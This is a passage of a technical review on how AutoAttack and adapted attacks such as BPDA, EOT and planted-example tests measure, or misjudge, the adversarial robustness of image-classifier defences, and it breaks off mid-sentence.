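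They also compared AutoAttack with PGD, using the shortened process where the full gradient needed too much memory. ADP is an older purification defence that Croce and colleagues had also tested:

| Defence | Threat model | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| ADP | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | $L_2$, 0.5 | 81.70% | 79.45% |
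| ADP | $L_2$, 0.5 | 79.57% | 73.32% |

AutoAttack's error is much smaller under the $L_2$ norm, so the same defence can look well tested in one threat model and badly tested in another.

*ADBM* (2024) also found PGD with EOT stronger than AutoAttack, and suggests that the defence's randomness may disturb Auto-PGD's step-size rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because Croce and colleagues had reduced ADP's robust accuracy to 33.7% using only ten steps of Auto-PGD, with 200 gradients averaged at each step. That is almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure.

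Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in how earlier evaluations computed gradients. In some code, rounding made the gradient computation use slightly different time steps from the defence. Other evaluations averaged too few random draws. Kassis et al. corrected such faults, averaged up to 128 draws, and found AutoAttack significantly stronger than in earlier work.

Earlier tests had purified each adversarial picture once and checked the answer. Kassis and colleagues then also changed the scoring, counting an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to an error, and accuracy fell below 17.19%. This rule is much harsher, because each extra purification is another chance of an error. It is reasonable for a spam filter, where a sender can try again, but less so where the attacker gets one attempt. Classifying many purified copies and taking a majority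 vote restored part of the robustness.

Researchers disagree about how to adapt an attack to these defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) blamed AutoAttack's failure on vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness, and added a second loss to deal with them. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that averaging gradients over all purifications makes attacks ineffective, and concentrated on the vulnerable purifications. According to Kassis and colleagues, both changes made the attack weaker than a standard one with correct gradients, so an attack designed for a defence can do worse than a general one.

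The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of two defences. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarial training was more robust than purification under PGD with EOT, but less robust under AutoAttack. Researchers still use AutoAttack for such comparisons. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses a version with full gradients so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training.

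In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) test a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. They report 76.63% robust accuracy against AutoAttack's version for random defences, compared with 71.29% for DiffPure. Stronger attacks have brought DiffPure far below 71.29%, so beating that figure is weak evidence of robustness. The paper's other tests included PGD, Square Attack and images made to fool another network, which are also general-purpose attacks.

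### A front end that hides the gradient

The largest error comes from a defence with no obvious obstacle to gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection, which carries the input past the network's layers and normally helps gradients pass through. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with very small updates. The trained denoiser masked the gradient, even though it barely changed the picture and every part of it was differentiable.

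Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles, which choose one of three networks each time they classify a picture. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18, a common image classifier:

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with gradients that bypass the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 2% | 76% | – |
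| Random choice of three networks with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice makes Square Attack's score comparisons unreliable. With both in place, Auto-PGD with EOT and Square Attack together still left accuracy at 70%. An attacker who knows the design can treat the front end as if it returned the picture unchanged and compute the gradient of the classifier alone.

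The error was even larger when the three classifiers had themselves been adversarially trained with a small limit of 2/255. On 500 pictures, accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack but only 18.2% on pictures generated against the classifier without its front end. For this test, Boytsov and colleagues used the packaged version of AutoAttack for random defences, which contains only Auto-PGD, and added Square Attack to it.

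Random choice alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Against ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, AutoAttack left 29% to 47% accuracy, depending on how the networks had been trained, while plain PGD left about 65%. Boytsov and colleagues built the front-end models to study the evaluation, not as a serious defence. But their training method worked on all three image datasets they tried, so a developer could produce the same effect by accident.

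### Ensemble everything everywhere

"Ensemble everything everywhere" proposes a defence that makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise, and feeds them to the network together. The defence then takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The paper tested it with AutoAttack. It also showed that cat-like features appeared when a blank picture was changed until the model saw it as a cat, which suggested that the model's gradients were meaningful.

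CrossMax limits the influence of any single layer. Suppose three layers give these scores:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −2 |

An attacker who has fooled only layer 3 can make the average favour "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's row, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from that class's column. For each class it returns one of the resulting scores, here the second highest. The cat column becomes 0, 0 and −8, so "cat" scores 0 and is the prediction.

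This rule also disrupts the gradient. A small change to layer 3's scores has no effect on the result unless it changes the order of the numbers, in which case a different layer suddenly determines the output.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, built their attack in stages. The team included Croce and Hein as well as Carlini and Tramèr:

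| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but computed on a model that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of the adapted PGD and Auto-PGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing CrossMax with an average made the largest single difference. Auto-PGD reached 13.8% when combined with the same replacement, EOT and a larger starting region, so the choice between PGD and Auto-PGD hardly mattered. The test used only 100 images, but a gap of 50 points is far larger than the sampling error.

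Adapted attacks can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An earlier version of this evaluation ran its attack in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could exceed the limit by up to ten times. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final pictures and checking them with a separate program.

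### Spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, each unit sends a spike only when its input exceeds a threshold. Its output is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Developers train these networks by replacing this slope with a smooth function called a surrogate gradient, as BPDA does in an attack.

One common choice is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right)},$$

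where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the function is. With $\alpha = 2$, it is 1 at the threshold and about 0.09 at a distance of 1. With $\alpha = 10$, it is 5 and 0.02. The sharper function is closer to the true step, but it gives the attack almost no information about units far from their thresholds.

Auto-PGD has no rule for choosing the surrogate gradient for a spiking network. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates and found that Auto-PGD's success depended heavily on which one it used. Evaluators have often reused the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can create a false sense of security, and instead tries several surrogates in turn until an attack succeeds.

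Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the sharpness separately for each unit and picture during the attack. Even with these better gradients, PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of iterations, so the team also wrote a new update rule. It keeps Auto-PGD's schedule for reducing the step size but scales each pixel's step by how much its gradient fluctuates. They conclude that earlier tests significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks.

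### Can Square Attack fill the gap?

AutoAttack includes Square Attack to test models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. But Square Attack relies on a better score meaning a better attack, and a defence can make that untrue too.

One of the nine test-time defences in Croce and colleagues' study adjusts each picture to make the classifier more confident in the class it has already chosen. This almost never changes the predicted class, but it makes the scores nearly flat, which causes numerical problems for both PGD and Square Attack. Its developers had reported 79.2% accuracy under a range of attacks. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and not the scores, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

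Other defences falsify the scores on purpose. They aim to stop real attackers who can only send queries to a model, so they don't claim to withstand white-box attacks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, analyse one called AAA. Let $L$ be the correct class's true lead over its strongest rival and $\tau$ a fixed interval length. The simplest version of AAA changes the scores so that the attacker sees a lead of

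$$2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L,$$

where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. With $\tau = 4$, a true lead of 7 appears as 5, and a true lead of 5 appears as 7. If a new square reduces the lead from 7 to 5, Square Attack sees an increase and discards the square.

An attacker who knows this can look for higher scores instead of lower ones. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling intervals to prevent this. Fu and colleagues made the attack switch direction whenever it stopped making progress, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defence breaks each interval into many short pieces, so that neither direction is reliable for long.

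Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, go further and compute the false scores from the model's own gradients. These scores lead random-search attacks to keep changes that hurt the attack and reject those that help it. Because the method isn't random, repeating a query and averaging the answers doesn't help the attacker.

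These output filters don't change the predicted class, so the protected model has the same adversarial examples as the unprotected one. A white-box evaluator can remove the filter and attack the underlying model, and the filter doesn't affect attacks that use only the predicted class. The standard Square Attack leaves the filter in place and relies on the output scores that the filter changes.

### Adversarial training and the leaderboard's rules

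AutoAttack does much better on adversarially trained models. These are ordinary networks with different weights, and their gradients usually remain informative. On the leading RobustBench defences, accuracy under AutoAE's automatically built attack ensembles was mostly less than 0.2 points below accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues write that later attacks have broken nearly all empirical defences, with adversarial training the notable exception.

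*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that even TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues designed its entry rules around what AutoAttack can test. They exclude three types of model:

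- **Models whose gradients are generally zero.** These require attacks without gradients, which tend to be weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardise because the right replacement depends on the defence.
- **Models that make random choices.** EOT isn't always enough to attack them. The same picture can also get different answers, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- **Models that run an optimisation for each picture.** Computing gradients through the optimisation is difficult or very expensive, and attacks on such models usually need several losses written by hand.

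In Croce and colleagues' experience, defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models. Because the rules exclude these models, AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench doesn't show that it is accurate on them. The leaderboard also accepts results from adapted attacks and lists them when they are lower than AutoAttack's.

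AutoAttack can misjudge a defence even if it satisfies all three rules. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied one that gives every class a "dummy" twin. The network learns to assign adversarial examples of cats to "dummy cat", which the defence then reports as "cat". This defence is deterministic and differentiable, and it runs no optimisation.

Suppose the scores are 3 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "dummy dog". By AutoAttack's usual criterion the attack has succeeded, because "cat" no longer has the highest score. But the defence still answers "cat". If $y$ is the correct class and $y'$ its twin, an attack really succeeds only when

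$$\max(z_y, z_{y'}) - \max_{i \neq y, y'} z_i < 0.$$

In the example, the left side is 6 − 4 = 2, so the attack has failed. Raising the score of "dummy cat" further would improve AutoAttack's loss but make the real goal harder to reach. Yu and colleagues' attack lowers the scores of both "cat" and "dummy cat". It reduced the defence's accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%.

### The errors compared

The table lists the cases with a direct comparison on CIFAR-10. The true errors may be larger. These cases do not represent defences in general, because researchers tend to build adapted attacks where they already suspect a problem.

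| Defence | AutoAttack | Adapted attack | Error in points | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ensemble with front ends | 90.8% | 18.2% | 72.6 | The front end masks gradients, and random choice weakens Square Attack |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 61.8% | 10.9% | 50.9 | CrossMax and random noise disrupt the gradient |
| Dummy classes | 58.61% | 29.52% | 29.1 | The loss rewards a harmless class |
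| ADP purification | 59.53% | 33.48% | 26.1 | Randomness and repeated processing |
| DiffPure purification | 63.60% | 46.84% | 16.8 | Randomness and inaccurate gradients |
| SODEF | 60.9% | 52.2% | 8.7 | AutoAttack passes on unaltered pictures |
| Purification with an auxiliary network | 67.0% | 58.4% | 8.6 | Unaltered pictures, and an attack on the wrong model |
| Leading RobustBench models, mostly adversarially trained | Varies | Varies (AutoAE, not adapted) | Mostly under 0.2 | Classification works as in an ordinary network |

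## How can an evaluator tell that an unadapted attack has failed?

The errors in the last table became visible only when someone built a stronger attack. An evaluator who has just run AutoAttack has no stronger attack to compare it with, and so must look for signs of failure in the results. Some signs are easy to check because they follow from facts that hold for every classifier.

### Simple checks

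Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** Many steps should find at least as much as one.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack.
- **Random sampling succeeds where the gradient attack failed.** They suggest trying at least 100,000 random points in the allowed region.
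- **A larger allowed change doesn't raise the success rate.** Every picture within the old limit is also within the new one.
- **Some pictures survive when any change is allowed.** With no limit, an attacker can replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, so accuracy must fall to zero.

The attack should succeed on most pictures even before the limit is removed entirely. Carlini and colleagues point out that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn any picture into the same solid grey. The classifier can give that grey picture only one answer, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, so robust accuracy at this limit is at most 10%. Any higher measurement proves that the attack missed changes that would have fooled the classifier.

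Another recommended check is to double the number of iterations. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. For a random defence, the evaluator can hold the random choices constant and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness was not the only obstacle.

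Comparing attacks image by image helps, because a black-box attack with a lower overall success rate may still fool the model on images where the white-box attack failed.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks for its defence. One step of PGD left 76.81% accuracy and 40 steps left 44.83%. Pictures made to fool another network left 70.13%, and a search of 100,000 random points per picture found no new adversarial examples. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 cut accuracy to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and the test meant to be unbounded cut it to 0%. The paper concludes that the defence does not mask gradients. That may be true, but AutoAttack left only 39.43% accuracy, so the PGD attack that passed every check had overstated robustness by more than five points. Carlini and colleagues warn that even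 a completely ineffective defence could pass their longer checklist.

### AutoAttack's automatic checks

Since September 2021, Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* software (2020) has included automatic checks for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient:

| Check | What it measures | What a warning suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | Whether the same pictures get different scores when the model runs again | The defence makes random choices | Use the version for random defences, which averages gradients |
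| Probabilities | Whether the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | The model returns probabilities instead of logits | Give the attack the logits |
| Zero gradients | Whether any picture has a gradient of exactly zero when Auto-PGD starts | Rounding, another non-differentiable part, or a numerical problem | Find the cause and apply BPDA or a different loss |
| Too few classes | Whether there are enough classes for the chosen losses and targets | The DLR loss is undefined, or the attack has more targets than wrong classes | Use cross-entropy or fewer targets |
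| Optimisation at inference | Whether the model computes gradients while it classifies | The defence adjusts the picture or itself before answering | Design an attack on the whole process |
| Square Attack | Whether it breaks pictures that survived the white-box attacks | The gradients are misleading | Give Square Attack more queries and restarts, and adapt the white-box attacks |

The warning about probabilities matters because even the DLR loss needs logits. For logits of 1000, 800 and 300, with the first class correct, the loss is −2/7 and has a usable gradient. If the model first converts the logits to probabilities, they round to 1, 0 and 0 in single precision, so the loss is −1 and its gradient is zero.

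A warning about random outputs can also have a trivial cause. Boytsov and colleagues note that developers sometimes leave a network in training mode by accident. If the network uses dropout, it then keeps switching off random units and behaves like a random ensemble. The evaluator should switch the network to evaluation mode and run the test again.

AutoAttack prints its warnings and continues the evaluation. Boytsov and colleagues say the warning about random defences is easy to miss and that they had applied AutoAttack to such defences without knowing it could fail. Following the warning can also hide masked gradients in a defence that combines them with randomness, like their ensemble with front ends. The packaged version for random defences contains only two forms of Auto-PGD, so it never runs the check that depends on Square Attack, which was the most likely to expose the masking.

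### Reading an evaluation log

Suppose an evaluator runs the standard version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a limit of 8/255 and gets this invented log:

| Stage | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 72.4% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 70.1% |
| FAB | 70.0% |
| Square Attack | 45.0% |

The largest change to any pixel value in the log is 0.0314, within the limit. The log's only warning is that Square Attack lowered the accuracy by 25 points.

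Robust accuracy on these 1,000 pictures is at most 45%, because the model gets 550 of them wrong, either unaltered or after a permitted change. The white-box attacks had more information than Square Attack, but they missed adversarial examples for at least 250 of the 700 pictures that survived them. The likely cause is gradient masking, though a bug in the gradient computation could produce the same results. Since there was no zero-gradient warning, the gradients are probably nonzero but point the wrong way.

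The defence's true accuracy under attack may be well below 45%, because Square Attack may also have missed many adversarial examples. It did so on k-Winners-Take-All, where an adapted attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The gap in the log makes 70% unusable as a measure of robustness, but it doesn't prove that this defence's accuracy will also fall to 0%.

The 250 pictures can also help to locate the fault. For each one, the evaluator can compute Auto-PGD's loss on the picture Square Attack found and compare it with the highest loss Auto-PGD reached. If Square Attack's picture has the higher loss, the loss was suitable but the search failed to maximise it, so the evaluator should look at the gradients or the step size. If Square Attack's picture has the lower loss, even a perfect search would have missed it, and the evaluator needs a different loss.

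### Indicators of attack failure

Square Attack is slow, and it can fail on the same pictures as the other attacks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), look for faults by examining the gradient attack itself. They define six indicators:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | A non-differentiable part or numerical instability | BPDA |
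| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the picture alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Random or very noisy gradients | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that isn't one | A programming error | Return the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early or used a poor step size | More iterations or a different step size |
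| Transfer failure | The picture fools the model under attack but not the complete defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include that part in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even when any change is allowed | The search is stuck where the loss is flat or misleading | Change the loss |

For the second indicator, they compute the loss $L_0$ at the picture and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001. The variability is

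$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

If the loss were 2.0 at the picture and 1.5, 2.6 and 2.3 at three nearby points (instead of 100), the relative differences would be 25%, 30% and 15%. Their average is about 23%, well above the 10% threshold.

The third indicator detects a common mistake, in which an attack returns its last picture even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries.

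The evaluator computes the first two indicators on a few pictures before the attack and fixes any fault they reveal. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators has triggered, the evaluator runs it again with no limit on how much it can change each picture. Pintor and colleagues say that the last two fixes in the table are hard to automate because they depend on how the defence works.

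They re-evaluated seven defences on 100 pictures each. The repaired attack is the original one after the fixes that the indicators called for:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
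| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise-based detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation trains a network whose outputs saturate, so cross-entropy has no usable gradient, but the DLR loss does. DLR can be weaker than cross-entropy against Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that adds an extra class for suspicious pictures, because the detector's scores can become almost equal, which makes the denominator of DLR tiny. Automatic step sizes were enough against ensemble diversity, whose original evaluation stopped PGD after ten steps.

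At least one indicator triggered whenever Auto-PGD left a defence with accuracy at least ten percentage points higher than the repaired attack did. Two indicators also correctly stayed active for the repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All, because the 9% accuracy it left was still too high. However, the test favours the indicators, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original evaluations they already knew to be wrong.

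The indicators are harder to interpret on stronger defences. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six robust models. On each model the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the picture, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. But two of these models also appear in Mao and colleagues' tests, where the chained attack lowered AutoAttack's result by only 0.08 and 0.57 points. As far as anyone has shown, then, an attack can get stuck far from the original picture and still measure accuracy within the small allowed region quite well.

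### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks rely on indirect signs of failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modify the defended model so that every test picture is known to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds one.

In the two-pixel example, the original picture is (100, 50) and each value may change by up to 8. The test has four steps:

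1. The evaluator chooses a random corner of the allowed region, such as (108, 42), and 999 random pictures slightly further inside it, where no value has changed by more than 7.6.
2. They keep all the layers of the defended network except the last and train a new last layer with two classes. The original and the 999 inner pictures belong to class A, and the corner picture belongs to class B.
3. If the new layer separates the two classes perfectly, (108, 42) is an adversarial example for the original picture. If it doesn't, the evaluator skips this picture.
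4. They run the attack on the new classifier, with the same settings as in the real evaluation.

Because most of the network is unchanged, whatever disrupts the gradient in the defence should also disrupt it in the test. Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer to match the range of the original logits, in case very large logits caused the disruption. The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass.

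The test must also be hard enough that randomly chosen pictures succeed clearly less often than the attack. Otherwise, a high score is weak evidence that the attack works. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the classes closer to the planted picture. On one CIFAR-10 defence, this lowered the scores of ordinary PGD and Auto-PGD, while FAB still succeeded every time. The scores matched the attacks' performance against the defence itself, where PGD left 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%.

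A defence with a detector needs two tests. In the regular test, the planted picture must be one the detector accepts. But the detector may accept nearly everything in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The inverted test therefore requires the attack to find a planted picture that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

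Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to thirteen published defences. The original evaluations of eleven failed. Two of the thirteen defences had not been broken before:

- An adversarial training method had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its developers' attack scored only 0.04. Their code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With these fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.
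- A detector had a reported accuracy of 99%, but the original attack ignored it and scored 0.26 and 0.63 in the two tests. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary picture scored 0.99, and accuracy fell below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked correctly, but its users had set it to move away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this, because its classifier always gets the original picture right. In the other evaluation, the test was too easy, and random pictures succeeded more than 75% of the time.

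A low score shows that the attack can't distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one, so its accuracy figure is poor evidence of robustness. The score doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defences, including two from AutoAttack, also failed the test. They had found enough adversarial examples to refute the original claims but had probably missed some.

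The new classifier has only two classes, so an evaluator can't use it to test Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The test also assumes that the last layer computes weighted sums. Zimmermann and colleagues had to change it for two defences that classify differently, and they expect the developers of unusual defences to design their own versions.

### When no warning appears

Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Even if no indicator triggers, a stronger attack may exist.

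A small change to Tramèr and colleagues' rounding example shows how a vulnerable model can avoid all of AutoAttack's warnings. As before, the model keeps 80% accuracy against FAB and Square Attack but only 10% against Auto-PGD. Let $r(z)$ be a logit rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.001, and let the defence return

$$\tilde{z} = r(z) - 0.1\,(z - r(z)).$$

A logit of 2.3417 becomes 2.34203, and 2.3419 becomes 2.34201. The scores differ from the true logits by less than 0.001, so the model classifies almost every picture as before. But between jumps, $\tilde{z}$ falls as $z$ rises, with a slope of −0.1. The gradient is nonzero but points in exactly the wrong direction, so Auto-PGD moves away from the adversarial examples.

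AutoAttack would report a robust accuracy of about 80% without a warning, because the model is deterministic, returns logits for ten classes and runs no optimisation, and Square Attack does as badly as it did before. Running Auto-PGD with no limit on how much it can change the input would probably reveal the problem, because following a reversed gradient makes the model more confident in the correct class, however large the change.

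## What does an expert change when adapting an attack by hand?

The fullest account of how experts repair failed attacks is the 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences. They recorded their first guesses and failed attempts as well as the attacks that finally worked, so that other researchers could learn how to find such attacks. Earlier papers on broken defences had usually presented only the final attack.

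### How the study worked

They chose defences from papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and each defence had to illustrate some idea clearly. When two defences used the same idea or looked likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they had selected, so they didn't pick out the successes afterwards. But because they selected for variety rather than at random, their results can't show what share of all defences would fail.

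For each defence, they first read the paper and the source code, looking for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable. They tested these hypotheses in small experiments, wrote a new loss, chose a way to optimise it, and repeated this until the attack worked. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues often started from a suspicious number. The developers of the detector that counts attack steps had tested it using PGD with two losses, and the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one and 32% with the other. Success rates with these losses normally differ by only a few percentage points, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault and looked at the code. The developers' PGD left out the sign function, so its steps shrank when the gradient did. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier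 is confident than when it is unsure.

### What they changed

An expert can change the loss, the way the attack computes gradients, the part of the defence it attacks, or the optimiser. These are examples of each from the study, all on CIFAR-10:

| What changed | Defence | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Picks the class whose fixed centre is nearest to the picture's features | Minimises the distance to a wrong class's centre | From 24% to under 0.5% |
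| Gradient computation | Mixes the picture with random other pictures and averages the answers | Computes gradients through the whole mixing process at every step | From about 57% to 43.9% |
| Part attacked | Combines four terms into a score for each class | Targets the only term that varies much between classes | To below 5% |
| Optimiser | Averages several networks trained to give diverse answers | Uses larger steps, more iterations, repeated runs and a second attack | From 48% to 0% |

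Two of these repairs didn't need an expert. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack also reduced the accuracy of the centre-based classifier and the diverse ensemble to zero, because it sets step sizes automatically and uses the DLR loss.

Tramèr and colleagues sort their techniques into six themes, and even the most common applies to only seven of the thirteen defences. As a rule, they keep the attack simple, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. The step-counting detector's developers had attacked it using four combined loss terms, some of them non-differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues instead used ordinary PGD to make a picture that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. They then ran a binary search along the line between this picture and the original for a point that withstood noise but was close enough to the class boundary to pass the step count. This attack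 reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

### BPDA with an identity replacement

Many defences clean the picture with a preprocessor $g$ and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. If $g$ contains rounding or another non-differentiable step, the attack gets no usable gradient through it. But the cleaned picture must still look like the original, so $g(x)$ is close to $x$. Athalye and colleagues exploited this with BPDA. In its simplest form, the attack computes gradients as if $g$ were the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

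$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Here $L(u)$ is the classifier's loss on a picture $u$. The attack runs the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and applies that gradient to the original.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, so that a value of 107 becomes 96. The attacker may change this value by up to 8, and the classifier's loss rises as the value rises. The true gradient is zero, so PGD would leave the value at 107. With BPDA and a step size of 2, the attack moves it to 109 and then 111, which both still round to 96. The next step reaches 113, which rounds to 128, so changing the pixel by 6 changes the classifier's input by 32.

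BPDA uses the replacement only to compute gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced the part in the forward computation, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was optimising against a different model. BPDA often needs extra iterations, since each step is only roughly right. The replacement can be any smooth function close to the real one, but Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA on functions that are far from differentiable. The step-counting detector's developers had tried that with two of their four loss terms.

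### EOT in numbers

EOT estimates the gradient of the average loss over a defence's random choices $r$ from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

Averaging $n$ computations divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. For a true gradient of 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 5, this gives:

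| Gradients averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.12 | 81% |
| 40 | 0.79 | 90% |
| 136 | 0.43 | 99% |

Each draw costs another full gradient computation, so the last few percentage points are expensive.

The averaging has to happen at every step. The developers of the defence that mixes pictures ran PGD several times and averaged the finished pictures, but each run had followed unreliable gradients, and averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the mixtures within each step, which brought accuracy down to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

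### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, argued that BPDA could not defeat their defence, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, for example the top tenth. They knew of no smooth approximation of this step. Even if one existed, they said, its errors would accumulate because the attack would have to use it in every layer. In their tests without the defended network's gradients, they used pictures made to fool other networks.

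The gradient leaves out the jumps in such a network's loss, so averaging gradients from nearby pictures need not help. Suppose that as one pixel value rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 per unit but jumps up by 0.3 every tenth of a unit. Over a whole unit, the loss falls by 1 and jumps up by 3, a net rise of 2. The gradient is −1 wherever it exists, so averaging any number of gradients also gives −1. Comparing the loss 8 units above the original value with the loss 8 units below it shows a rise of 32, so the attack should increase the value.

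Random changes make it possible to estimate the direction for all 3,072 values at once. A standard formula for this is

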